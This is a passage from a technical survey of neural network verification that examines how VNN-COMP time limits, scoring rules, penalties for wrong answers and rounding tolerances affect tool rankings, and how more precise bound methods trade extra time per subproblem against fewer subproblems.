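Curves cross like this when one method has a higher fixed cost but handles hard instances better. Davis and colleagues give the times for one easy and one hard instance. Marabou's existing rule took 0.22 seconds on the easy one and 537.62 seconds on the hard one. The new rule took 2.48 and 66.14 seconds, of which 2.17 and 7.01 seconds went on trying out splits. A test on just these two instances could have any of the following results:

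| Time limit | Solved with the existing rule | Solved with the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 100 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| 600 seconds | 2 | 2 |

Whoever sets the time limit can therefore determine which method wins, even without meaning to. On NAP, a set of 235 instances based on activation patterns, the full cactus plots also show the new rule solving fewer instances at low limits and more at higher ones. König found that the ranking of verifiers that use graphics processors can change with time too. On MNIST, MN-BaB solved more instances than α,β-CROWN at short times, but α,β-CROWN had solved more by the end, 2,247 against 2,103.

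A cactus plot does not show which instances each tool solved, so it cannot show whether two tools would solve more together than either would alone. On König's CIFAR-10 instances, Neurify solved 915 and VeriNet solved 841. Running both for 1,800 seconds each, instead of one for 3,600, would have solved 963, because VeriNet solved some instances that Neurify did not. König shows this with scatter plots in which each point is one instance and its coordinates are the two verifiers' running times.

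Survival curves, borrowed from medical statistics, contain much the same information as cactus plots. A survival curve shows the share of instances still unsolved after t seconds. When every run has the same limit, it is the cactus plot turned upside down and divided by the number of instances. It makes the median easy to read. On NN4Sys, both versions of Marabou solved more than half of the 120 instances, so the median time over all 120 is known exactly even though the timeouts leave the mean unknown.

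The two diagrams differ when limits vary between instances. Suppose four instances have a limit of 20 seconds and six have a limit of 100 seconds. A verifier solves five of the ten within 20 seconds. Two of the others reach their limit at that point, and three continue, one of which is solved at 50 seconds. A simple count gives four out of ten, or 40%, unsolved after 50 seconds. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, instead multiplies the half of all runs still unsolved after 20 seconds by the two thirds of continuing runs still unsolved after 50. This gives an estimate of 33% unsolved if every run had continued for 50 seconds.

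This estimate assumes that the stopped runs would have fared like the ones that continued. The assumption fails if hard instances get longer limits. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, described by Ladner and colleagues, a program rewrites existing networks to make them harder to verify, and the rewritten versions get three times the limit. The assumption also fails when a method returns "unknown" before the time limit. That method will never reach a verdict, so its running time is better treated as infinite than as cut short.

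### Long tails

Programs that solve hard combinatorial problems tend to have running times with a long right tail, where most runs are short and a few are extremely long. In *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions*, Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) ran each of five randomised programs for SAT and planning problems 100 times per instance, changing only the random seed. In most of their seven data sets, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the running time follows a bell curve, fit the times best. They kept only instances that the program always solved within the limit, so their data exclude the cases where the tail would be longest.

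A log-normal distribution shows how much a tail can distort an average. Suppose a verifier has a median running time of 10 seconds and the natural logarithm of its running time has a standard deviation of 3. The results then depend on the limit as follows:

| Time limit | Timeouts | Mean over solved instances |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 22% | 15 s |
| 1,000 seconds | 6% | 69 s |
| 10,000 seconds | 1% | 221 s |
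| None | 0% | 900 s |

The verifier is the same in every row. Without a limit, the 6% of runs that last more than 1,000 seconds would account for 93% of the total computing time. An experimenter who stops runs at 1,000 seconds never sees how long these runs would take, even though they contribute most of the true mean.

The evidence about tails is more piecemeal for neural network verifiers. Khedr and colleagues list the raw times from their comparison, which vary greatly between images even on one network at one radius. PEREGRINN needed 0.27 seconds for one image and 467 seconds for another. Neurify's times on the smallest network, at the smaller radius, do not look log-normal. Nearly every verdict took less than a fifth of a second, and most of the remaining runs, roughly a third of the total, continued to about 600 seconds without a verdict. Raising the limit from one second to ten minutes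 therefore produced almost no additional verdicts there.

These figures describe differences between instances, whereas Eggensperger and colleagues measured repeated runs on the same instance. The two kinds of variation may follow different distributions, so a log-normal fit for SAT solvers is weak evidence about how many more verdicts a neural network verifier would reach with a longer limit.

### Certified accuracy at a time limit

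Certified accuracy depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network, because a timeout lowers it just as a counterexample does. Raising the limit can increase certified accuracy without any change to the network.

Ladner and colleagues describe an experiment with three pairs of networks and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each pair has a standard network and a wider version, and the two CIFAR-10 networks compared earlier are one of these pairs. The ranges below again run from the certified accuracy to what it would be if every image that timed out were robust.

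| Images and radius | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
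| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so none of the comparisons is settled. But if the same share of timeouts is robust for both networks in a pair, the standard network stays ahead in the second pair and the wide one stays ahead in the third, whatever that share is. In the first pair, the wide network overtakes the standard one if that share is more than about 74%.

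A share that high is plausible, because verifiers tend to find violations early. Some evidence comes from Challenging Certified Training, a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built from the same six networks. He sorted the instances by how long α,β-CROWN had taken and drew ten from each network, 60 in total. Of each ten, two took under 10 seconds, two took 10 to 100 seconds, three took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three timed out.

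In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, more than any other tool, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple, which does not split, also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. α,β-CROWN's extra search thus increased the number of proofs but not the number of counterexamples, which fits the idea that most images still undecided after a long run are robust.

The 38 verdicts amount to 63.3% of the instances, but this is not comparable with the 95% in the original experiment. Kaulen deliberately made timeouts 30% of the sample, when they were only 5% of the original runs. The time limit was also shorter. VNN-COMP allows at most six hours for a whole benchmark, an average of six minutes for each of these instances, while the original runs had almost 17 minutes each.

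## How does the annual competition weigh speed against wrong answers?

VNN-COMP scores each instance separately. Under the 2026 rules, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, a correct verdict earns 10 points, whether it is "holds" or "violated". A timeout, an "unknown" or a crash earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Running time affects the score only if the tool exceeds the time limit.

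On the first ACAS Xu instance, for example, ten tools proved the property within the 116-second limit. The fastest, nnenum, took 0.99 seconds and the slowest, NNV, took 98.3. Each earned 10 points, whereas a PAR-k average would have given them different scores.

For each benchmark, a set of related instances, the organisers score a tool's total points as a percentage of the highest total any tool reached, so the best tool gets 100. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores. The 12 instances of cersyve, which covers safety certificates for control systems, therefore together carry as much weight as the 1,080 instances of safeNLP, which covers sentence classification.

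In 2026, the two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, both scored 100 on 13 of the main track's 24 benchmarks, so any difference in their speed on those benchmarks had no effect on the ranking. The competition report includes a cactus plot for every benchmark, but the plots don't count toward the score.

### How the rules changed

The competition used to give fast tools a small bonus. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, by Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), lists 2 extra points for the fastest tool on each solved instance and 1 for the second fastest. Times below one second counted as one second, and times within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equal, so several tools could share the bonus. The bonus depended on rank, so a tool that beat its rival by one second gained as much as one that won by a hundred. The penalty for a wrong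 answer that year was 100 points.

The bonus disappeared in 2023, when the penalty also rose to 150 points. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) state both changes in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* but give no reason for either. The values have stayed the same since. The 2024 rules, described by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, only spelled out that timeouts, errors and unknowns earn zero, and split the benchmarks into a regular and an extended track. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it.

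### Time limits, start-up time and hardware

Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses the time limit for each instance, but the limits may add up to at most six hours, so a proposer who wants more instances has to accept shorter limits. The 186 ACAS Xu instances get 116 seconds each, which adds up to just under six hours. The 1,080 safeNLP instances get 20 seconds each, while the 18 instances of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, get an average of 20 minutes.

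Two benchmarks in 2026 have listed budgets above the cap, although the rules list no exceptions. LinearizeNN, which involves a controller for taxiing aircraft, has 15 hours for 60 instances, or 15 minutes each. ML4ACOPF, which involves networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid, has 11.5 hours for 69 instances, or 10 minutes each.

Some benchmark proposers also enter tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, one of them with outside collaborators. A proposer's choice of time limit can decide which tool wins, though the vote gives the other teams some control.

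The cap also keeps costs down. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines, which Müller and colleagues priced at about three dollars an hour in 2022. The time limits for all 2026 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours. At the 2022 price, a tool that timed out on everything would cost about $440, and thirteen such tools would cost about $5,800.

Each team picks one of three machines of equal cost, so the competition compares what users get for the same money. One machine has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, another has 32 cores and a recent GPU, and the third has 8 cores and an older GPU. A tool that cannot use a GPU can run on more processor cores instead. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on the 32-core machine.

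Müller and colleagues explain that loading a machine learning library and acquiring a GPU at start-up can take about five seconds, which would dominate the measured time on easy instances. In practice, people usually analyse many instances without restarting the program, so the organisers measure each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and do not count it. In 2026, start-up time ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales. Without a time bonus, excluding start-up time only extends the time limit, so ACT could run for almost 31 seconds on a safeNLP instance with a nominal limit of 20.

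### When does guessing pay?

Suppose a tool is about to time out and could guess the verdict instead, with probability p of being right. A timeout earns 0 points, and the guess earns on average

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150.

This is positive only if p is above 15/16, or 93.75%, because one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. Under the 2022 rules, the threshold was 10/11, or about 91%, and about 89% for a guess fast enough to earn the full bonus. Both changes in 2023 made guessing less attractive.

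The effect of a wrong answer on the final score also depends on the benchmark. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowers a tool's total on a benchmark by 160 points. On safeNLP, where the best total in 2026 was 10,800, that lowers the tool's final score by about 1.5. On ACAS Xu, where the best total was 1,860, it lowers the final score by 8.6. On cersyve, eleven correct answers and one wrong one add up to −40 points, so a single wrong answer cancels all the points a tool earns on that benchmark.

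However, in the 2026 results, a negative total on a benchmark counts as zero. A tool with no points on a benchmark loses nothing by guessing wrong, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. The threshold of 15/16 applies in full only to a tool with at least 150 points on the benchmark.

### False proofs that no rival refutes

The calculation also assumes that the organisers notice every wrong answer, but they generally do not know the correct verdict. When tools disagree, a tool that answers "violated" has to supply a valid counterexample. A "holds" answer comes with no evidence and counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample.

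Let q be the probability that the property holds, and d the probability that some rival finds a counterexample if the property fails. A tool that guesses "holds" incurs the penalty with probability (1 − q)d, and guessing raises its expected score if this probability is below 1/16. The q needed for this falls quickly as counterexamples become harder to find.

| Chance that a rival finds an existing counterexample | Guessing "holds" pays if the property holds with probability above |
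|---|---|
| 100% | 93.75% |
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 10% | 37.5% |
| below 6.25% | any value |

The deterrent is therefore weakest on instances where counterexamples, if there are any, are hardest to find.

The results of SuperSimple, the minimal baseline entered by Konstantin Kaulen, give an idea of how much a dishonest tool could gain. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly moves an input towards a violation and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed region.

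On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 200 instances from two image classifiers, SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples, as many as any other tool. It verified no instances, partly because the proposers had removed the images that a simple bound could verify. It scored 330 points. If it had printed "holds" for the other 167 instances, and no rival had found a counterexample that it missed, it would have scored 2,000. α,β-CROWN, which won this benchmark, scored 1,600 for 160 verdicts.

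The same trick would have been riskier on TinyImageNet, another benchmark with 200 instances. SuperSimple found 35 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 39, so rivals would have refuted at least four of the guesses. That would have left SuperSimple with at most 1,360 points, below the winning total of 1,780 but far above the 350 it earned.

One entrant, SobolBox from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, answers "holds" without a proof. It samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and answers "holds" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 SobolBox received credit for 204 "holds" verdicts, and only two of its answers were counted as wrong. On LinearizeNN, it shared first place with a perfect score.

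Two tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and its successor n2v, include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The scoring treats such a guarantee the same as a proof. Neither tool had an answer counted as wrong in 2026.

The most striking unrefuted result in 2026 came from ViT, a benchmark of 200 instances from small vision transformers. These are image classifiers with a more complicated structure than ordinary ReLU networks. ACT returned "holds" on all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks and α,β-CROWN's benchmark score dropped to 61.5.

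ACT's ViT answers may all be correct, but there are reasons for caution. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties, against α,β-CROWN's 127, and it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The proposers of ViT had also used a strong attack to remove most images with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. Excluding ACT's ViT answers would not change the order of the tools in the final ranking.

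A false proof has turned up on the same benchmark before. Marabou finished second in 2023, and in a footnote to that year's report its developers thank the α,β-CROWN team for discovering that Marabou's competition version was unsound on ViT. Marabou called the optimiser Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed on instances where one was expected.

### Scores and wrong answers in 2026

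The regular track had 3,373 instances and a maximum score of 2,400. The "wrong" column includes "violated" answers without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
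| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

NeuralSAT would probably have finished third without its 94 wrong answers. It gave 86 of them on safeNLP, where its 963 correct verdicts earned 9,630 points but the penalties came to 12,900, so its score for that benchmark was zero. The other eight also reduced its score to zero on a smaller benchmark. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" in all 94 cases, its final score would have been about 1,866, ahead of PyRAT.

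The competition can penalize a bug in a tool's output as heavily as an unsound proof. Agate's developer, David Shriver, traced its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. On ACAS Xu, Agate proved 85 properties correctly but scored −6,050 points because of 46 wrong answers.

SuperSimple solved 49% as many instances as the winner but scored only 28% as much. Much of its count came from safeNLP, where it solved 823 instances, but large benchmarks have no extra weight in the final score. Kaulen entered it partly to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer separate good tools from simple ones. One malware classification benchmark is nearly that easy, since SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances. On CORA's benchmark, it solved 147, only five fewer than the best tools.

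### Rounding errors and the checking of counterexamples

Even a counterexample can be disputed, because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs that run the same network but add its terms in a different order can therefore get slightly different outputs.

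In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of results. In the first, a counterexample had to break the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network, while the second allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool (2025) | Score, no tolerance | Solved | Wrong | Score, small tolerance | Solved | Wrong |
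|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 1,600.0 | 2,575 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 1,360.1 | 2,425 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 1,218.5 | 2,090 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 954.6 | 1,854 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 697.3 | 1,082 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 740.8 | 1,596 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 529.0 | 1,057 | 437 |

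SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, although neither the tool nor its answers had changed. Its credited "holds" verdicts fell by the same number, 382, from 1,122 to 740. With the tolerance, the organisers accepted more counterexamples from rival tools, and these contradicted SobolBox's answers. The 382 properties are not necessarily all violated, since a property can hold by less than a millionth.

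The change turned 382 of SobolBox's correct answers into wrong ones, which removed 61,120 points before normalisation but lowered its final score by only 64. Once a tool's total on a benchmark is negative, further wrong answers there don't reduce its final score.

Ladner and colleagues object that a tolerance changes the problem. If the allowed inputs or outputs grow slightly, a property that holds may become violated, and two contradictory answers can both count as correct. The 2026 rules therefore require the input of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network with a fixed version of standard software, on the processor of the machine type that the team chose, and check the output in two steps:

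1. If the output breaks the property exactly, the tool earns 10 points, and any tool that answered "holds" gets the penalty.
2. If the output breaks the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns 10 points, but the counterexample cannot be used against a "holds" answer.

Two tools can still both earn points under this rule when they give contradictory answers, and this has happened at least once. α,β-CROWN earned points on all 50 instances of an adaptive cruise control benchmark in the extended track, with 34 "holds" verdicts and 16 "violated" verdicts. Vibecheck earned points for 17 "violated" verdicts on the same benchmark, and neither tool received a penalty. On at least one instance, therefore, α,β-CROWN must have earned points for "holds" and Vibecheck for "violated".

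The organisers call the rule a compromise. Their own run of the network also rounds its results, so it does not establish what the network would output in exact arithmetic, which many verifiers assume.

Rounding errors can also make a verifier return "holds" for a property it has not proved. This can happen when the exact upper bound on an output is slightly above the threshold and the computed one is slightly below. The usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this sense on ordinary processors, but they do not make that claim for GPUs. α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The competition gives no credit for protection against rounding errors, so a developer who slows a verifier down by adding it can only lose points, unless the protection prevents a wrong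 answer that a rival would have exposed.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Benchmark designers can make false proofs easier to detect by building instances whose answers they know. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, half of them solvable, and translated them into networks much as the NP-completeness proof does. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on this benchmark, which reduced its score from 650 points to zero.

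SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for standard searches to find. In the 2025 version, every property was violated, so any "holds" answer probably meant the tool had a bug. But a team could avoid all penalties on this benchmark by never answering "holds". In 2026, only some of the 60 instances had hidden counterexamples, and five tools each earned points for 14 "holds" verdicts.

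In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, n2v 14, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7, while CORA and SuperSimple found none. A tool that ran SuperSimple's search and then guessed "holds" would have had 45 or more guesses refuted, leaving its total thousands of points below zero.

α,β-CROWN also lost first place on its own team's benchmark because of one wrong answer. It gave 59 correct verdicts and one wrong one, for 440 points. Vibecheck gave 53 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, and won with 530.

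The organisers do not yet base scores on the known answers, though Ladner and colleagues list this as something to explore. For now, a false "holds" on these benchmarks carries no penalty if no other tool finds the counterexample. On SoundnessBench this affects few instances, because the two leading tools find most of the hidden counterexamples.

### Evidence for "holds"

The Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, which tests tools that check ordinary computer programs, depends much less than VNN-COMP on rivals to expose mistakes. Beyer and Strejček explain in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* that every task comes with an expected result, so the organisers can check each answer against it. Before the final results, teams can challenge tasks they consider faulty. SV-COMP also has separate rankings for proving programs correct and for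 finding errors, whereas VNN-COMP combines both kinds of verdict in one score.

For many types of task, the SV-COMP organisers also ask for a witness, a file of evidence that a separate program called a validator can check. Witnesses can support either verdict. In 2026, the validators for C programs examined 229,118 witnesses from the verification track. The organisers also cut the processor time for checking a witness of correctness from 15 minutes to 5.

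A neural network verifier can supply similar evidence by writing out its proof. For a method based on branch and bound, the proof is the tree of splits plus a short argument for each final region. For example, the earlier network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the property is that the output is at most 1.5. When x is between 0 and 1, the output equals x, so a counterexample in that region would need x to be above 1.5 and at most 1, which is impossible. A checker can confirm this without knowing how the verifier found it.

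The same idea works for any region that linear programming can settle. The verifier records one number for each constraint. The checker multiplies each constraint by its number and adds the results, and the sum must be an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1. It can do this in exact arithmetic, which removes the doubt about rounding in the verifier's calculations.

Longer searches produce longer proofs. With interval bounds, the version of this network with 20 inputs and a threshold of 20.5 required 1,048,576 final regions. If the argument for each region consisted of 60 numbers of 8 bytes each, the whole proof would be about 500 megabytes, and the checker would have to check every region.

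Writing the proof also slows the verifier, but under the current rules a modest delay would lose it few points. A tool that became 20% slower would lose only the ACAS Xu instances that it previously solved in the last 19 of the 116 seconds. The tool would get no extra points for the proof, since a "holds" answer earns 10 points with or without one. The competition's longer-term goal is to make proofs mandatory for "holds" verdicts, which would stop unrefuted guesses from scoring and keep tools like SobolBox from claiming that a property holds based on samples alone.

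## When is a more precise analysis worth its extra time?

The total time of a branch and bound run is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time per subproblem. Tighter bounds lower the first number, because the verifier can close regions earlier, but they raise the second. Suppose a verifier needs N₁ subproblems with a loose analysis, at c₁ seconds each, and N₂ with a tighter one, at c₂ seconds each. The tighter analysis is faster overall if

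c₂ / c₁ < N₁ / N₂.

An analysis that leaves a tenth as many subproblems therefore saves time as long as each subproblem takes less than ten times as long. But nobody knows N₁ and N₂ before the run. The formula also applies mainly to properties that hold, because on a violated property the verifier can stop as soon as it happens to find a counterexample, however loose the bounds are.

### The straight-line bound

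The worked example from the first section sums ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ) over n inputs between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic needs 2^(n+1) − 1 bound computations to prove that the output is at most n + 0.5.

A slightly more precise analysis keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs. Let z be the input of an unstable unit, with a lower bound l below zero and an upper bound u above it. Over this range, the graph of ReLU is flat from l to 0 and then rises to u. The straight line between its endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u), never lies below the graph, so

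ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the line is (z + 1)/2. Applying it to both units gives

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals because they contain no x. Adding up the n pairs gives an upper bound of n, which proves the property without a split.

For n = 10, one computation with lines replaces 2,047 with intervals, so using lines saves time if that computation takes less than 2,047 times as long as one with intervals. For n = 1, it has to take less than three times as long. The extra work is roughly one pass back through the network, so lines save a lot of time at n = 10 and may save none at n = 1.

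Using lines does not always remove the need to split. The triangle network from the first section has three inputs between 0 and 1 and sums ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) over the three pairs of inputs. Its maximum output is 2, but intervals give an upper bound of 6 and lines give 3. A verifier that uses lines therefore still has to split to prove that the output is at most 2.5. This proof takes 11 bound computations if each split fixes which of two inputs is larger.

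### From intervals to linear bounds

Zonotopes are one step up in precision from intervals. A zonotope stores each value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. In the one-input example, let x = e₁. The tightest zonotope for ReLU(x) is 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂, where the new variable e₂ covers the approximation error, and the one for ReLU(−x) is 0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃. Their sum is 0.5 + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which lies between 0 and 1, so zonotopes also prove this property immediately. The drawback is that every unstable unit adds a variable, which the verifier has to carry through all later layers.

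Linear bound propagation, of which CROWN is the best-known version, works backwards from the output. It replaces each unstable ReLU with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the unit's weight, until the bound is a linear formula in the inputs, whose minimum over a box is easy to compute. The upper line is the one given above. The lower line is αz, with α anywhere from 0 to 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise.

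A small network from *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these steps. Its output is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7. The input x₁ lies between −1 and 2, and x₂ lies between −2 and 1. Suppose the verifier must prove that the output is at least −1.5. The true minimum is −1, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.

Interval arithmetic gives z₁ a range of [−2, 22] and z₂ a range of [−13, 5], so its lower bound on the output is 0 − 5 = −5. CROWN uses z₁ as the lower line for the first unit and 5(z₂ + 13)/18 as the upper line for the second:

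output ≥ z₁ − 5(z₂ + 13)/18.

Substituting the formulas for z₁ and z₂ gives a minimum of about −3.17 over the box. This is tighter than −5 but does not prove the property.

α-CROWN treats the lower slopes as adjustable and improves them by gradient ascent, the method that trains neural networks. In this network, a slope of 0 would give −5 and a slope of 1 is already the best choice, so the optimisation gains nothing. In larger networks it often does, but each step repeats the pass through the network. Zhou and colleagues use 20 steps on some of their benchmarks.

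β-CROWN adds the constraints that come from splits. Consider the half of the problem where z₁ ≤ 0. The first unit outputs 0 there, but making only that replacement gives a bound of −5, because the calculation still covers inputs where z₁ is positive. Since z₁ is never positive in this half, the verifier can add βz₁ to the lower bound for any β ≥ 0 and the result remains valid. The best value, β = 25/18, raises the bound to about −2.78. The remaining error comes from the line for the second unit, which still assumes that z₂ can reach 5.

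### Linear programs and exact formulations

A linear programming solver can handle all these constraints together and find the best bound the relaxation allows. An exact formulation, called a mixed-integer program (MIP), goes further by giving each unstable unit a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If the unit has input z and output y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

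With δ = 0 the constraints force y to be 0, and with δ = 1 they force y to equal z. Letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1 turns the exact problem back into a linear program with the same straight-line upper bound. A MIP solver therefore runs its own branch and bound, typically solving a linear program for each subproblem.

Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, measured how much tighter each step makes the bounds on hidden units. They used MNIST networks from VNN-COMP, with these averages per instance:

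| Method | Width of a unit's range | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2,028 | 634 |
| CROWN | 96 | 302 |
| α-CROWN | 54 | 269 |
| MIP for each unit | 12 | 102 |

Switching from intervals to CROWN removes over half of the unstable units for little extra work. The MIP step removes another 167, but Zhao and colleagues requested 512 processor threads for it and allowed up to 30 seconds for each bound. They kept the programs small by including only a few consecutive layers in each. This gave slightly tighter bounds than including all the earlier layers, averaging 12.4 wide rather than 12.9, probably because the larger programs ran out of time more often.

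Semidefinite programs are another way to improve on linear bounds, because they can describe how pairs of values vary together. They are most useful when the allowed inputs form a ball, which happens when the limit is on the Euclidean size of the whole change to an image. The corners of a box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times for an MNIST image, so bounds that start from the box cover many inputs that are not allowed.

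Full semidefinite programs require too much computation for networks with more than about 10,000 units, according to Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. They instead derive linear bounds from a semidefinite program, which keeps the fast backward pass. On one large MNIST network, their method proved 82.5% of the images robust without splitting, in an average of 5 seconds each, while β-CROWN proved none within its 150-second limit.

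The results were more mixed on a CIFAR-10 network whose training had not limited how quickly its outputs can change. An earlier version of the method took 8 seconds per image and proved 9% of the images. The new version took 25 seconds and proved 39.5%, and with branch and bound it took 49 seconds and proved 49%. β-CROWN took 122 seconds and proved 12.5%. The new version was both more precise and faster than β-CROWN, whose looser bounds required more splitting than it could finish.

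### Where the middle of the range wins

In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) tested three levels of precision inside the same branch and bound verifier. The middle level, which they call Proximal, approximately solves the linear program on a GPU and stops after 100 steps. The results below are for 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 units. Each timeout counts as one hour, the full limit, and the time per subproblem is the average time divided by the average number of subproblems.

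| Bounds on the output | Average time | Subproblems | Time per subproblem | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear propagation | 3,043 s | 736,415 | 4 ms | 84% |
| Approximate linear program | 499 s | 80,704 | 6 ms | 10% |
| Exact linear program | 1,237 s | 2,737 | 452 ms | 17% |

Moving from the first row to the second cuts the number of subproblems by a factor of nine and makes each one about 50% slower. The true saving is larger, because most of the runs in the first row stopped before they finished their search. Moving from the second row to the third cuts the number of subproblems by another factor of 29, but each one takes 73 times as long, so the total time more than doubles.

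Part of that factor of 73 comes from hardware. Gurobi solved the exact programs on six processor cores, while the GPU handled 200 subproblems at once, which greatly reduced the average time per subproblem.

In a separate test that timed the bound computation alone, the approximate linear program took about a thousand times as long as CROWN, but in the table it adds only 50% to the time per subproblem. One likely reason is that this verifier also updates the bounds on hidden units after every split, whichever method it uses for the output. When such fixed work takes up much of the time on a subproblem, a tighter bound adds relatively little to the total.

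The exact linear program fares worse on larger networks. On a network with 16,643 units, the verifier that used it processed an average of 32 subproblems per property, at about 40 seconds each, and timed out on 26% of the properties. De Palma and colleagues' full verifier, BaDNB, processed 2,064 subproblems in an average of 211 seconds and timed out on 5%. BaDNB also has a better splitting rule, so the bounds do not explain the whole difference.

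A verifier can also save time by computing the bounds on hidden units only once, before the first split. A split can tighten the bounds in every later layer, but updating them takes up to two computations per unit, or thousands for a medium-sized network. De Palma and colleagues found that computing these bounds only at the start increased the average number of subproblems from 15,750 to 43,953 on the network with 6,244 units. But the average time fell from 248 to 230 seconds, because each subproblem took about a third as long.

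Chiu and colleagues similarly optimise the most time-consuming part of their bound for the original problem and keep those settings for every subproblem. The verifier does this step only once, so the extra time spent on precision matters less the longer the search runs.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation without removing any real counterexample. GCP-CROWN, another method in the α,β-CROWN verifier, takes cuts from a MIP solver and includes them in linear bound propagation. On large networks, the solver may not find any cuts before the time limit.

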